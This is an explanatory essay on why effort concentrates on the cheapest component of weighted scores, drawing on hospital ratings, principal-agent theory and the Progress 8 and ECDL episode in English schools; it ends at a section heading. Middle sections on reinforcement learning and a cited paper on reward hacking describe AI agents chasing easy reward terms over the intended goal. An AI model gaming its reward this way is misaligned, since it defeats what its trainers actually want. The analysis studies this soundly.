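# Why effort goes to the cheapest component of a weighted score

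## Weighted scores and the effort they attract

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements of one thing. Hospital regulators, education ministries and international bodies publish such scores, and engineers who train AI models build them too, usually because no single measurement captures what they care about. Examples include the United Nations' Human Development Index for countries and the hospital star rating from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal health insurance agency. Each measurement is a component, and the number the designer multiplies it by before adding the components together is its nominal weight.

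When money or reputation depends on a weighted score, the people being scored have a reason to work on whichever component raises the total most per hour of work, because their time and budgets are limited. The score's designer may have considered that component minor.

### Why health services build composites

People in health care have argued about these scores at length. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) attributes their popularity to policy-makers' interest in patient choice, public accountability and quality assurance. A patient choosing a hospital can do little with dozens of separate figures, and the CMS rating drew on 57 at the time of the paper. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) describes how executives use a single score to compare their hospital with the best ones, and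 how insurers use it in pay-for-performance schemes, which tie part of a hospital's income to its overall result.

Shwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that a composite score doesn't help a manager decide what to fix. To improve the score, the manager has to look at the components one by one. The manager then sees each component's weight and can start working out which components to push.

### The sum and its scales

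In its usual form the score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a component and each w is its nominal weight. Designers usually choose weights between zero and one that add up to one. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre, calls this weighted sum by far the most widespread way to add components.

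Minutes, percentages and survey marks can't be added together directly, so the designer first converts them to a common scale, a step called normalisation. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common method, min-max, which subtracts the lowest recorded value, divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, and scales the result to run from 0 to 100. Another method, the z-score, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that one unit equals the typical spread among those being compared.

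Normalisation changes how many points a real improvement is worth. Suppose the fastest hospital in a country treats a certain emergency in 20 minutes and the slowest in 120. Min-max normalisation to a 0–100 scale, reversed so that faster times score higher, makes each minute saved worth one point. If the slowest hospital took 220 minutes instead, each minute saved would be worth half a point, even though the component's weight is unchanged.

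Some schemes sort values into bands, so an improvement raises the score only if it crosses a cut-off. Barclay and colleagues describe an English rating of stroke care with a component for the median time to thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves clots. A hospital scored 100 if that time was under 30 minutes and 90 if it was between 30 and 40. They object on statistical grounds that 29:59 and 30:01 are the same performance but scored ten points apart. The bands also meant that a hospital gained nothing by cutting its time from 39 minutes to 31, then gained ten points by cutting two more minutes. Barclay and colleagues suggest interpolating between the cut-offs, so that 37 minutes scores 93 and each minute cut in that range earns one point.

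### What a weight fixes and what it leaves out

If a score weights one component at 0.6 and another at 0.2, a one-point drop in the first lowers the total by 0.6. If any remaining components stay the same, the second must rise by three points (0.6 / 0.2) to restore the total. The two weights determine only how many measured points of one component offset a point of the other.

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange between its components, and they think that most designers have misunderstood their own weights. These rates depend on the units used to measure the components. A component's importance does not, yet the standard advice is to give more weight to components that matter more. They imagine an index of sustainability in which a country may lose one percentage point of protected species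 if it gains 100 million euros of GDP, which is 100 euros a head in a country of a million people. Some indices express GDP as a share of the leading country's figure. In their example, the 100 million is one thousandth of the leader's total GDP, while the 100 euros is about three thousandths of its GDP per head. A designer who switches from total GDP to GDP per head therefore has to cut the weight on GDP to roughly a third to keep the same rate of exchange, even though their view of how much GDP matters has not changed.

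However the designer interprets the weights, they don't measure how much effort a point takes. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, as before, and a point on the first component takes ten hours of staff time while a point on the second takes one. An hour on the first adds 0.06 to the composite and an hour on the second adds 0.2, more than three times as much, although the second has only a third of the weight. A component's return per unit of effort is the rise in the composite from one more hour (or pound, or training step) spent on it.

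Returns can differ even when weights and costs are both equal. Shwartz and colleagues show it with one imaginary hospital and three types of adverse event, meaning harm that befalls patients in its care:

| Type of event | Patients at risk | Events | Rate | Composite after preventing 10 events (0.456 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.422 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.400 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.372 |

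The composite here is the plain average of the three rates, so a lower score is better. Preventing ten type C events improves it two and a half times as much as preventing ten of type A, because ten is a larger share of 40 patients than of 100. Preventing four type C events improves the score as much as preventing six of type B or ten of type A. Shwartz and colleagues assume that every event takes the same effort to prevent, and the designer weights the three types equally, but the hospital still gains most per event by preventing type C.

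Shwartz and colleagues' remedy is to weight each rate by the number of patients at risk. Preventing ten events of any type then lowers the composite from 0.400 to 0.350, so no type offers a larger gain per event prevented. They accept that these weights encourage hospitals to target whichever events they can most easily reduce.

### One component can stand in for another

In a weighted sum, a gain on one component can offset a loss on another, at a rate set by the weights. Suppose a hospital's score gives half its weight to safety and half to waiting times. A hospital that scores 60 on each and a hospital that scores 30 on safety and 90 on waiting times both have a composite of 60, so a reader who sees only the composite cannot tell them apart. This property is substitution between components, usually called compensability in the literature on indices.

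The OECD handbook gives an example with four equally weighted components: inequality, environmental degradation, GDP per head and unemployment. A country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a country with 6 on all four. Munda and Nardo point out that in an environmental index of this kind, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

Managers can concentrate on the component that is easiest to improve because a weighted sum lets gains there offset a poor result elsewhere, such as on safety. They can keep ignoring safety as long as those gains come fast enough and the easier component still has room to rise. If a poor safety result capped the total, they could not ignore it for long.

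### Where the weights come from

Designers of health care scores do not always seem to consider this when they choose weights. Barclay and colleagues compared five composites of hospital quality or safety and found no apparent justification for the weights in two of them. The CMS rating's weights had a justification, but the reason for their precise values was unclear. NHS England gave every question in its patient experience score the same weight, saying it had no robust evidence for anything else, but Barclay and colleagues point out that it had no such evidence for equal weights either.

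PSI-90, a US patient safety composite, originally gave more weight to more common incidents, regardless of how badly they harmed patients. Pressure ulcers got 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery. The agency responsible has since revised the composite. Weighting by frequency can also worsen a hospital's score when it prevents incidents. In a hypothetical example from Shwartz and colleagues, where the weights are recalculated from one hospital's own events, preventing ten type A events worsens the composite from 0.508 to 0.538, because weight shifts to type B, which has a higher rate. PSI-90 based its weights on events pooled across all hospitals, so a single hospital would have had little effect on them.

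Choosing the components of a score also weights the topics they cover, which is easy to miss because nobody has to state those weights. Fifteen of the 57 measures in the CMS rating concerned cardiovascular disease, including half of the 16 heavily weighted measures of deaths and readmissions. The OECD handbook also warns that giving every measure equal weight favours the topic with the most measures.

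The handbook also reviews more deliberate methods. Some derive weights from correlations in the data. In others, experts divide a budget of 100 points or compare components two at a time. The resulting weights vary a good deal. In an index of countries' technological achievement, patents get 17 per cent of the weight by one statistical method and 9 per cent by paired comparison. South Korea ranks fifth under equal weights and second under the paired comparisons. Barclay and colleagues say that different weights might produce almost any ranking.

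None of these methods accounts for the effort needed to raise a component by a point. This may be harmless for an index that only describes countries. It matters more when the score decides somebody's pay, because the designer has published the weights and the people being scored will know, at least roughly, how much effort each component takes.

### Neglect, gaming and cheap points

Complaints about performance measures often conflate several problems. Kelman and Friedman distinguish two of them in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*. Effort substitution means cutting effort on things that nobody measures, and gaming means making performance on a measure look better without improving it. Effort substitution is different from substitution between components, which is a property of the score's arithmetic.

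Concentrating effort on the component that is cheapest to improve differs from both neglecting unmeasured work and gaming the score. Consider a hospital scored on waiting times and infection rates. Nurses who stop talking to patients' families because the score doesn't cover it are neglecting unmeasured work, while clerks who record arrivals twenty minutes late are gaming the score. But suppose the managers find that one extra triage nurse would shorten waits considerably, while lowering infections would mean rebuilding a ward, so they spend the whole year's money on triage. The score gives weight to both components, the records are accurate, and patients do wait less, but the infection rate doesn't change.

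A gain in the easiest component may be real, or it may come from falsifying records, which is often the easiest way to raise a component. In that case, gaming and crowding occur together. A shift of effort towards one component is not enough to tell whether the gain is real.

Kelman and Friedman's own evidence suggests that a measure under heavy pressure can improve for honest reasons. They studied the target that no patient in an English emergency department should wait more than four hours, using data from all 155 hospital trusts. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. That finding covers only the side effects they looked for. Because they studied one target and not a weighted sum, their evidence also can't settle how hospitals divide effort among components.

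Improving the easiest component first is good management if the gains are real and the weights match what a point on each component is worth to the designer. It becomes a problem when the weights have another basis, such as a vague sense of importance, or are equal only because there was no evidence for unequal ones. It is also a problem when the designer would never have accepted the trade, such as faster triage in exchange for more infections. In these cases, effort departs from the intended balance, which is the division of effort or improvement among components that the designer wanted.

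### The same sum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and scoring the results. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a piece of text. The training program draws sampled outputs according to those probabilities, and other software scores them. The score is often a weighted sum, in which case each component is called a reward term. A model learning to write computer code might get one reward term for passing tests, another for following a required layout, and a small one for brevity. The training program then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring outputs less probable. Each such change is called an update, and a training run consists of a great many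 updates.

In training, a limited number of updates and limited room to change the model play the part of effort, though nobody decides to spend them on the easy points. The number of updates is limited because computing time costs money. Trainers also often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, since large changes can damage abilities it already had. A few early updates may be enough to teach the layout, while learning to pass harder tests could take most of the run or never happen.

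The parallel with a hospital is loose in one respect, because a manager can work on a new ward for a year before it earns any points. An update to the model depends only on differences in score among outputs the model has already produced. If none of those outputs has yet earned a reward term, that term has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

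## Predicting where effort will go from weights and costs

The designer of a weighted score can estimate before launch where people will spend their time if they try to maximize their score. This requires knowing the weights and roughly how quickly each component rises with effort. Economists call whoever is judged by the score the agent and whoever sets it the principal. The agent may be a teacher, a hospital or a piece of software.

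Give the agent a fixed budget of E hours, of which e₁ go to the first component, e₂ to the second and so on. After eᵢ hours of work, component i has risen by fᵢ(eᵢ) points. The agent wants to make the weighted total of these gains,

w₁f₁(e₁) + w₂f₂(e₂) + … + wₙfₙ(eₙ),

as large as possible without spending more than E hours.

### The equal-returns rule

Let fᵢ′(eᵢ) be the number of points that component i gains from one more hour, after the eᵢ hours already spent on it. That hour adds wᵢfᵢ′(eᵢ) to the composite, which is the component's return per unit of effort. At a hospital, one more hour on waiting times might add 0.3 to the composite, while one more hour on infections might add 0.2. Moving an hour from infections to waiting times would then raise the composite by about 0.1. Managers can keep raising the composite this way until the two returns are equal or no hours are left to move from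 infections.

At the best division, therefore, wᵢfᵢ′(eᵢ) is the same for every component that gets effort, and no higher for any component that gets none. The exception is a component that has reached its maximum. It may have earned more points per hour than all the others until then, but more effort on it adds nothing. In a purely theoretical paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) give the same conditions for an AI agent that divides limited computation among several aspects of quality. They point out that such an agent may abandon an aspect entirely.

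How unevenly the agent divides its effort depends on the shape of fᵢ. If every hour on a component gains the same number of points, the agent puts all its effort into the component with the highest return until that component reaches its maximum score, then moves on to the next best.

Early points are usually easier to gain than later ones. A simple model of this is fᵢ(eᵢ) = aᵢ√eᵢ, where aᵢ measures how responsive the component is to effort. Under this model, four hours gain twice as many points as one. The return on another hour is wᵢaᵢ/(2√eᵢ). Setting this equal to a common value μ and solving for the hours gives eᵢ = (wᵢaᵢ)²/(4μ²), so effort is proportional to (wᵢaᵢ)². At equal weights, a component twice as responsive as another gets four times the effort, or 80 of 100 hours if they are the only two components. Doubling a component's weight changes the division of effort as much as doubling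 its responsiveness.

The result doesn't depend on a fixed budget. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) let people change their behaviour as much as they like, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. If changing one behaviour doesn't affect the cost of changing another, each behaviour moves by its weight divided by its cost coefficient. At equal weights, a behaviour with four times the cost coefficient moves a quarter as far. This is the square-root model stated in reverse, because if the cost rises with the square of the gain, the gain rises with the square root of the cost.

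Björkegren and colleagues also estimated such costs, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, and each week the researchers offered randomly chosen participants money to change one behaviour, such as making more calls. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. People manipulated texts, which cost little to send, more than calls. Average call length was easier to change than its variability. Because these payments rewarded one behaviour at a time, they measured costs but not how people divide their effort. Later the researchers paid participants if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Scoring rules that accounted for the estimated costs classified people more accurately than standard rules, which indirectly supports the cost model.

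### A worked example

Suppose a score has three components, A, B and C, each out of 100, and an agent has 100 hours to work on them. Within each component, every point takes the same number of hours.

| Component | Weight | Start | Hours per point | Return per hour | Hours it gets | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0.3 | 60 | 2 | 0.15 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 100 |

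The composite starts at 50. C has the smallest weight, but raising it by a point takes only half an hour, so the agent starts there. Twenty hours raise C by 40 points and add 8 to the composite. C has then reached saturation, with little or nothing left to gain. The agent spends the other 80 hours on B, which also rises by 40 points and adds 12. The composite ends at 70, and the agent has spent no time on A, which carries half the weight.

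If the hours had followed the weights, as a designer might have expected, 50 would have gone to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. This would have raised A to 52.5, B to 75 and C to 100, for a composite of 68.75. The agent gains only 1.25 points by departing from the weights, so somebody who cared about A for its own sake might keep to them. It is much safer to predict that C fills up first than that A gets nothing, because an hour on C adds more than two and a half times as much to the composite as an hour on B, while an hour on B adds only 0.025 points more than an hour on A.

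The agent puts A ahead of B only if w_A/4 is greater than w_B/2, which means that A's weight must be more than twice B's. If C keeps its weight of 0.2, the switch comes when A's weight passes 0.533. Raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.53 and cutting B's to 0.27 doesn't change the agent's hours, but at 0.54 and 0.26, all 80 hours move from B to A. Displacing C takes a larger change, since its weight would have to fall below a quarter of B's before the agent turned to B first.

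These sudden jumps come from assuming that each extra point on a component always takes the same number of hours. Under the square-root model, with responsiveness proportional to the points gained per hour in the table (0.25, 0.5 and 2), A would get about 8 hours, B 11 and C 81, provided that C did not reach its maximum. A small change in the weights would then move only a few hours. Real components probably fall somewhere between these cases. A hospital may shorten its waits steadily by rearranging shifts, then find that any further gain needs a new building.

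### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the classic treatment of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They ask what a principal should pay for when one agent has several tasks. The agent chooses how much attention tᵢ to give each task, at a personal cost C(t₁, …, tₙ). The principal observes only noisy measures of what that attention produces, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of measure i. The rates correspond to the weights in a composite score, and the variable part of the pay corresponds to the score.

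In the simplest version, each measure equals attention plus noise, and an agent who works on every task adds attention to each task i until αᵢ equals the cost of a little more. Two tasks are substitutes if time on one raises the cost of further time on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. For most of the article, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost depends only on total attention, so another hour costs the same on any task. Every task that gets attention must therefore pay the same at the margin, and a task that gets none must pay no more than that. This is the equal-returns rule, except that the agent also chooses the total number of hours.

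To keep an agent's attention on several tasks at once, the principal has to reward them at equal rates, after adjusting for how strongly each measure responds to work. In the worked example, the weights must be proportional to the costs, roughly 0.615 for A, 0.308 for B and 0.077 for C. An hour on any component then adds 0.154, up to that component's maximum, so the score gives the agent no reason to prefer one component to another. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) assumes that an agent who is indifferent in this way will follow the principal's wishes.

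In the article's best-known proof, a homeowner hires a contractor and can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without this care. They also assume that people will do some work without extra pay, because they enjoy it up to a point, and will divide that work as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality then makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends no time on care. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

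The problem is milder when every component of a composite is measured, but the components still compete for attention. A strong reward for a poorly measured task makes the agent's pay depend heavily on luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. The principal therefore lowers the reward rate for that task, and has to lower the rate for the well-measured task too, or the agent's attention will shift to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a principal can encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Similarly, in the worked example, a designer can bring A ahead of B by raising A's weight or lowering B's. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, though, lower rates also lead the agent to do less work overall, which can't happen when the budget of hours is fixed.

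They also consider dividing the tasks between two people. If the tasks can be separated freely, it is best to give one person the easily measured tasks and the other person the rest. Strong incentive pay for the first job then doesn't draw attention away from the second.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from employment contracts. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. They attribute the difference to ownership. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant and has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it to raise this month's sales. The pattern fits the model, but the evidence compares whole contracts and doesn't show how an agent divided hours among the components of a known score.

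### When no set of weights will work

In the examples so far, an hour of work raises a single component. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) allow one action to raise several. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among possible actions, some of which the designer wants and others the designer would rather prevent. The designer sees only the components. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which uses of effort a designer can induce by choosing the scoring rule.

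Their main example is a course graded on a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the total and an hour of studying adds 2, so the student cheats. If the weights are equal, an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. With these constant returns, studying is at least as good as either alternative if neither weight exceeds two thirds.

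If cheating and copying become effective enough, no choice of weights will make studying the student's best option. Matching the effect of an hour of studying on both marks now takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is faster. If cheating and copying each gained 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each, leaving 12 minutes of the hour to raise one of the marks further.

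Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test is exact. They define κ (kappa) as the least effort that can match one unit of the desired effort on every component. It can't be more than 1, because the desired effort always matches itself. If κ is below 1, no rule that rewards higher components can induce the desired effort, since the agent can always switch to the mix that takes less effort and use the leftover effort to raise its score. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum can induce it. When the designer wants a mixture of actions, the test applies to the whole set. If the designer can induce one mixture, they can induce any other mixture of the same actions, though the weights may have to change.

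The second half of the proof shows why linear rules are enough. When no swap would save effort, duality, a standard theorem about linear programmes, guarantees a set of values for the components under which no action earns more per hour than the desired one. The designer can use those values as weights, after adjusting for diminishing returns. So if some rule that rewards higher component scores can produce a given use of effort, a weighted sum can too.

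This is a weaker defence of weighted sums than it may appear, because "induce" here means only that the desired effort is one of the agent's best choices, possibly tied with others. In the worked example, each kind of work raises one component, so no swap can match it with less effort. By the theorem, the designer can therefore induce any division of the hours that stays below the maximums. But with constant costs, the weights that achieve this (0.615, 0.308 and 0.077) make all such divisions equally good for the agent, including ones that spend no time on A. Some other way of combining the components might make the desired division the only best one.

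Good weights can also be hard to find. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct a case in which two sets of weights each lead the agent to take only the desired actions, but their average leads the agent to put effort into an undesired one. A committee that settles disagreements by averaging its members' weights could therefore end up with a worse score than any member proposed.

### When the cheapest points are the right ones to chase

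There is a good argument for letting agents put their effort where it raises the score most. In Wang and Huang's model, the ideal division of effort satisfies the same equal-returns rule, with each component's true value in place of its weight. If the weights are proportional to those values, an agent who maximises the score divides effort as a fully informed designer would have requested. Suppose a point on A, B and C in the worked example is worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The agent is then right to leave A at 40, because the 80 hours that went to B added 12 to the composite and would have added only 10 on A. If the designer dislikes that result, the weights didn't express what the designer wanted.

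The argument holds only if each weight equals the true value of one more point on that component. When the weights are wrong, the agent makes real improvements in the wrong places. Suppose the true values in the example are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. C should still get its 20 hours, because its points take so little time to gain, but the remaining 80 should go to A. That plan would produce a true gain of 18. An agent who follows the published weights produces a true gain of only 12, although the composite rises by 20. A third of the attainable benefit is lost, even though the agent has done nothing dishonest. Barclay and colleagues found hospital composites whose weights had no apparent justification, so designers can't assume that weights match true values.

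A reward also works less well when people can raise the measure without doing useful work. Holmström models this with a measure e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is useful work and e₂ is manipulation, and the principal benefits only from e₁. A stronger reward produces more of both, so the best reward rate is lower than it would be if every measured unit were genuine. His real-world example is Wells Fargo, a US bank that rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers. As the sales targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about 2.6 million dollars, and the bank paid 185 million dollars in penalties.

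In this case, the agent wastes effort and the score is false. If all of C's gain in the worked example comes from altered records, the composite is 70 when the true figure is 62. Spending those 20 hours on A instead would have raised the true figure to 64.5. Correct weights don't prevent this, because the agent responds to how much effort a recorded point takes, whether the point is true or false.

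The last condition is that the values add up, so that a point on one component is worth the same whatever the other scores are. This fails when a component is essential, like the contractor's care in Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof. A good total can then hide a serious weakness. Suppose A, B and C are safety checks on a machine that is only as safe as its worst result. The agent's plan leaves that result at 40. Spending 80 hours on A would have brought it level with the others at 60, and the remaining 20 hours could have raised all three to about 63. No fixed weights express this value correctly, because another point on A is worth something only while A is the lowest.

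### What weakens the prediction

People often care about their work apart from the score. Wang and Huang represent this with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The agent acts as if each component's weight were λ times the published weight plus (1 − λ) times its true value. They devised this for AI agents, but it applies equally well to people who care about their work. With the earlier true values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, C still comes first, but A overtakes B once λ drops below 0.75. So if more than a quarter of the agent's motivation comes from the real purpose of the work, the 80 hours go to A and the prediction from published weights is wrong.

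The effect of motivation depends on whether people care about working in general or about a particular task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor enjoys working but has no preference between tasks, so even a very small bonus draws all the contractor's attention to one task. A nurse who cares specifically about infections will keep working on them when another task has a slightly higher return, but may switch if the difference is large. In the worked example, B returns 0.15 and A returns 0.125, a difference small enough that this kind of loyalty could easily overturn the prediction.

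Work on one component may also help another. If each hour on A also raised B by just over a twelfth of a point, an hour on A would add more to the score than an hour on B, because that gain is worth just over 0.025 at B's weight. A designer who estimates the effort for each component separately will miss this. In the classroom example, studying is the slowest way to raise either mark but the best way to raise both. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their total-attention model rules out complementary tasks. In their more general version, a reward for teaching basic skills becomes more attractive if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, and less attractive if the two compete.

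In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when pay rises in a straight line with the measures, a noisy component attracts as much effort as a precise one with the same weight and the same average response to effort. The noise exposes the agent to risk, but the agent can't reduce that risk by working more or less, because it depends on the weight and the variance of the noise, not on the hours worked. In practice, an agent may take longer to notice that work on a noisy component raises pay. The model leaves this out because its agent already knows the average response.

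The principal has a reason to account for noise when setting weights. If the tasks don't affect one another's costs and the noise is independent across tasks, the best weight for task i is its true marginal value divided by 1 + rcᵢσᵢ². Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, cᵢ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. If rcᵢσᵢ² equals 1, the best weight is half the true value. A careful designer may therefore choose weights that differ from true values, accepting some misdirected effort to reduce the agent's risk.

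The result about noise also fails when the reward comes in steps. Holmström describes salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, those who are far below the target or already past it may delay sales until the next month. A hospital whose composite score feeds into a star rating faces similar steps. If it is just short of the next star, it may work on whichever component can raise its score enough by the deadline, even if that component would give a poor return over a whole year.

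All these calculations assume that agents know their costs and optimise perfectly. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open what happens when agents make systematic mistakes or have different costs. Björkegren and colleagues allow costs to differ by giving each person a level of "gaming ability" that scales how far their behaviour moves. If everyone has the same ability, their behaviour shifts by the same amount, and a decision rule can still tell people apart as well as before, although they may all have wasted effort. If ability varies, a high score may show only that someone found the rewarded behaviour easy to change. The model treats every such change as manipulation, so it doesn't cover real improvements, such as a hospital shortening its waits.

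Differences in cost can also mislead a designer who looks only at averages. Suppose a second hospital has the same starting values and weights as the one in the worked example, but a point on A takes it 2 hours instead of 4. Its return on A is 0.25, so after filling C it spends its remaining 80 hours raising A from 40 to 80 and does nothing about B. On average across the two hospitals, A and B have each risen by 20 points. They appear to have received equal attention, but each hospital has ignored one of them.

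## Estimating the cost of a point before launch: English schools

To predict where effort will go, a designer needs to know how hard it is to gain a point on each component, but usually knows only the weights. The designer can estimate the difficulty while the score is still a draft by working out how someone who cared only about a high total would get one.

### Five questions for each component

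For each component, the designer needs answers to these questions:

1. What is the cheapest action that earns a point? It may be better work, but choosing what to submit or whom to enter often takes less effort.
2. How many hours or pounds does that action take? If people disagree, try a low and a high figure and see whether the conclusion changes. An action that replaces something the agent already does costs only the difference between the two.
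3. How many points can it yield? Subtract the points from whatever it displaces, multiply by the weight, and find out where the supply ends.
4. Who reports the data, and do they gain from a high figure?
5. Can an easy item stand in for a hard one? A slot that accepts several items is as cheap as the cheapest of them. If a rule counts two items as equal, check it against the results of people who have done both.

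Dividing each component's points by the effort they take gives its return per unit of effort. Ranking the components by return shows where effort would go first under the equal-returns rule, and the designer can compare this order with the intended balance. Rough figures are enough when one return is several times another, and teachers or ward managers can often supply them in an afternoon.

Progress 8, the government's headline measure of secondary schools in England, is a good case for testing this because there are records of what schools did after it was introduced.

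### Ten weighted slots

Progress 8 uses pupils' results at 16, mostly in GCSEs, which are national single-subject exams usually taken after two-year courses. The Department for Education counts up to eight qualifications per pupil. Maths counts twice, and so does English if the pupil takes both language and literature, which makes ten weighted slots.

| Slots | Weight out of 10 | What can fill them |
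|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | GCSE English language or literature |
| Maths | 2 | GCSE maths |
| Academic | 3 | The pupil's best three results in English Baccalaureate (EBacc) subjects, such as sciences, languages, history and geography |
| Open | 3 | The best three remaining results, from GCSEs or approved non-GCSE qualifications |

The department compares each pupil's total with the average for pupils who had similar results at age 11, and divides the difference by ten. A school's score is the average over its pupils, so +0.5 means its pupils averaged half a grade more per slot than similar pupils elsewhere.

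Based on the fifth question, one would expect schools to work hardest on the open slots, because they accept such a wide range of qualifications, even though an extra grade in English or maths counts double. Under the Department for Education's *Technical Awards 2018*, a level 2 technical course could count only if it was at least as large as a GCSE, which meant 120 guided learning hours (roughly, hours with a teacher). A larger course, even one of 240 hours, still counted as one GCSE, so schools had a reason to look for the smallest course that qualified.

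The exam boards, which earn more when more schools enter pupils, assigned these hours themselves. Ofqual, the exams regulator, published criteria for setting the hours and could review them, but its requirements did not apply to the qualification that caused the trouble until 30 June 2016.

### What an ECDL took to teach

That qualification was the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using a computer and common applications. In September 2013, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, introduced a version for schools that could fill an open slot.

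The most quoted figure for the ECDL's teaching time is three days. Phillips, in *Uptake of three-day ICT ‘GCSE’ soars 2,000 per cent*, traced it to the PiXL Club, a network that advises schools on raising results. PiXL told its 1,300 members that some schools planned a three-day intensive course once pupils had finished their other GCSEs. It suggested entering "vulnerable" pupils, for whom the ECDL would be an "insurance policy". The advice concerned an older measure, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs, and schools then applied the idea to Progress 8.

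A commenter under the article, writing as if on behalf of BCS, disputed the figure, saying that most pupils took the course over 12 or 24 months, that some schools just added intensive revision at the end, and that nobody could teach it in three days. How many schools taught it each way is unclear, so an auditor would use both the official figure of 120 hours and an estimate of about 18 hours, based on three six-hour school days.

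### What it earned

Pupils who took the ECDL in 2015 averaged 52 points in it, equivalent to an A, and 38 points in their GCSEs, a little below a C. A grade was worth six points, so they did more than two grades better in the ECDL. Phillips reports these figures in *ECDL lifts GCSE grades, but Ofqual uneasy*, citing Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data.

FFT Education Datalab, as the group is now called, later made the comparison grade by grade with 2016 results, on the scale that Progress 8 used that year:

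| ECDL grade | Points in the tables | Average GCSE points of pupils with that grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred distinction | 8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Distinction | 7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Merit | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Pass | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A pupil who gets a distinction in the ECDL where an average GCSE result would otherwise have counted gains 2.4 points. If the course takes 18 hours, that is 0.13 points per hour. One more grade in maths is worth 2 points, so maths would match the ECDL only if a school could raise a pupil by a whole grade in 15 hours of teaching.

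If the course takes 120 hours, the return drops to 0.02 points per hour, and maths would yield more whenever a grade took less than 100 hours. But a course of that length needs a place on the timetable, most likely one that a GCSE of similar size would have filled. The swap then takes no extra teaching time and still gains 2.4 points. So even on the account most favourable to BCS, the generous conversion of grades into points would have been enough to make the ECDL worthwhile for schools, although the dispute over whether it took three days attracted most of the attention.

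Part of the difference in the conversion figures may be deserved, because some pupils may be better at using a spreadsheet than at their GCSE subjects. FFT Education Datalab also acknowledges that there are many other ways to rescale the points. Staufenberg's *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350%* provides a closer comparison from a single school. The school entered 196 of its 228 pupils for both the ECDL and GCSE ICT, which have a good deal in common and could both count towards its score. Every pupil who took the ECDL passed it, but only 40 per cent passed the GCSE.

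Because only the best three results fill the open slots, the gain also depends on which result the ECDL replaces. Suppose a pupil has open results of 5, 4 and 2. An ECDL distinction worth 7 replaces the 2, which adds 5 points to the total and 0.5 to that pupil's Progress 8 score. A pupil with an empty slot gains all 7 points, while one who already has 8, 7 and 7 gains nothing. Liam Collins, a headteacher who spoke to Phillips, said that schools with weaker intakes were less likely to fill all their slots, and these schools also had more to fear from inspectors, so they had the most to gain from each entry. The points available this way were limited, though, because one ECDL fills only one slot, which carries a tenth of the total weight.

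### How fast schools found it

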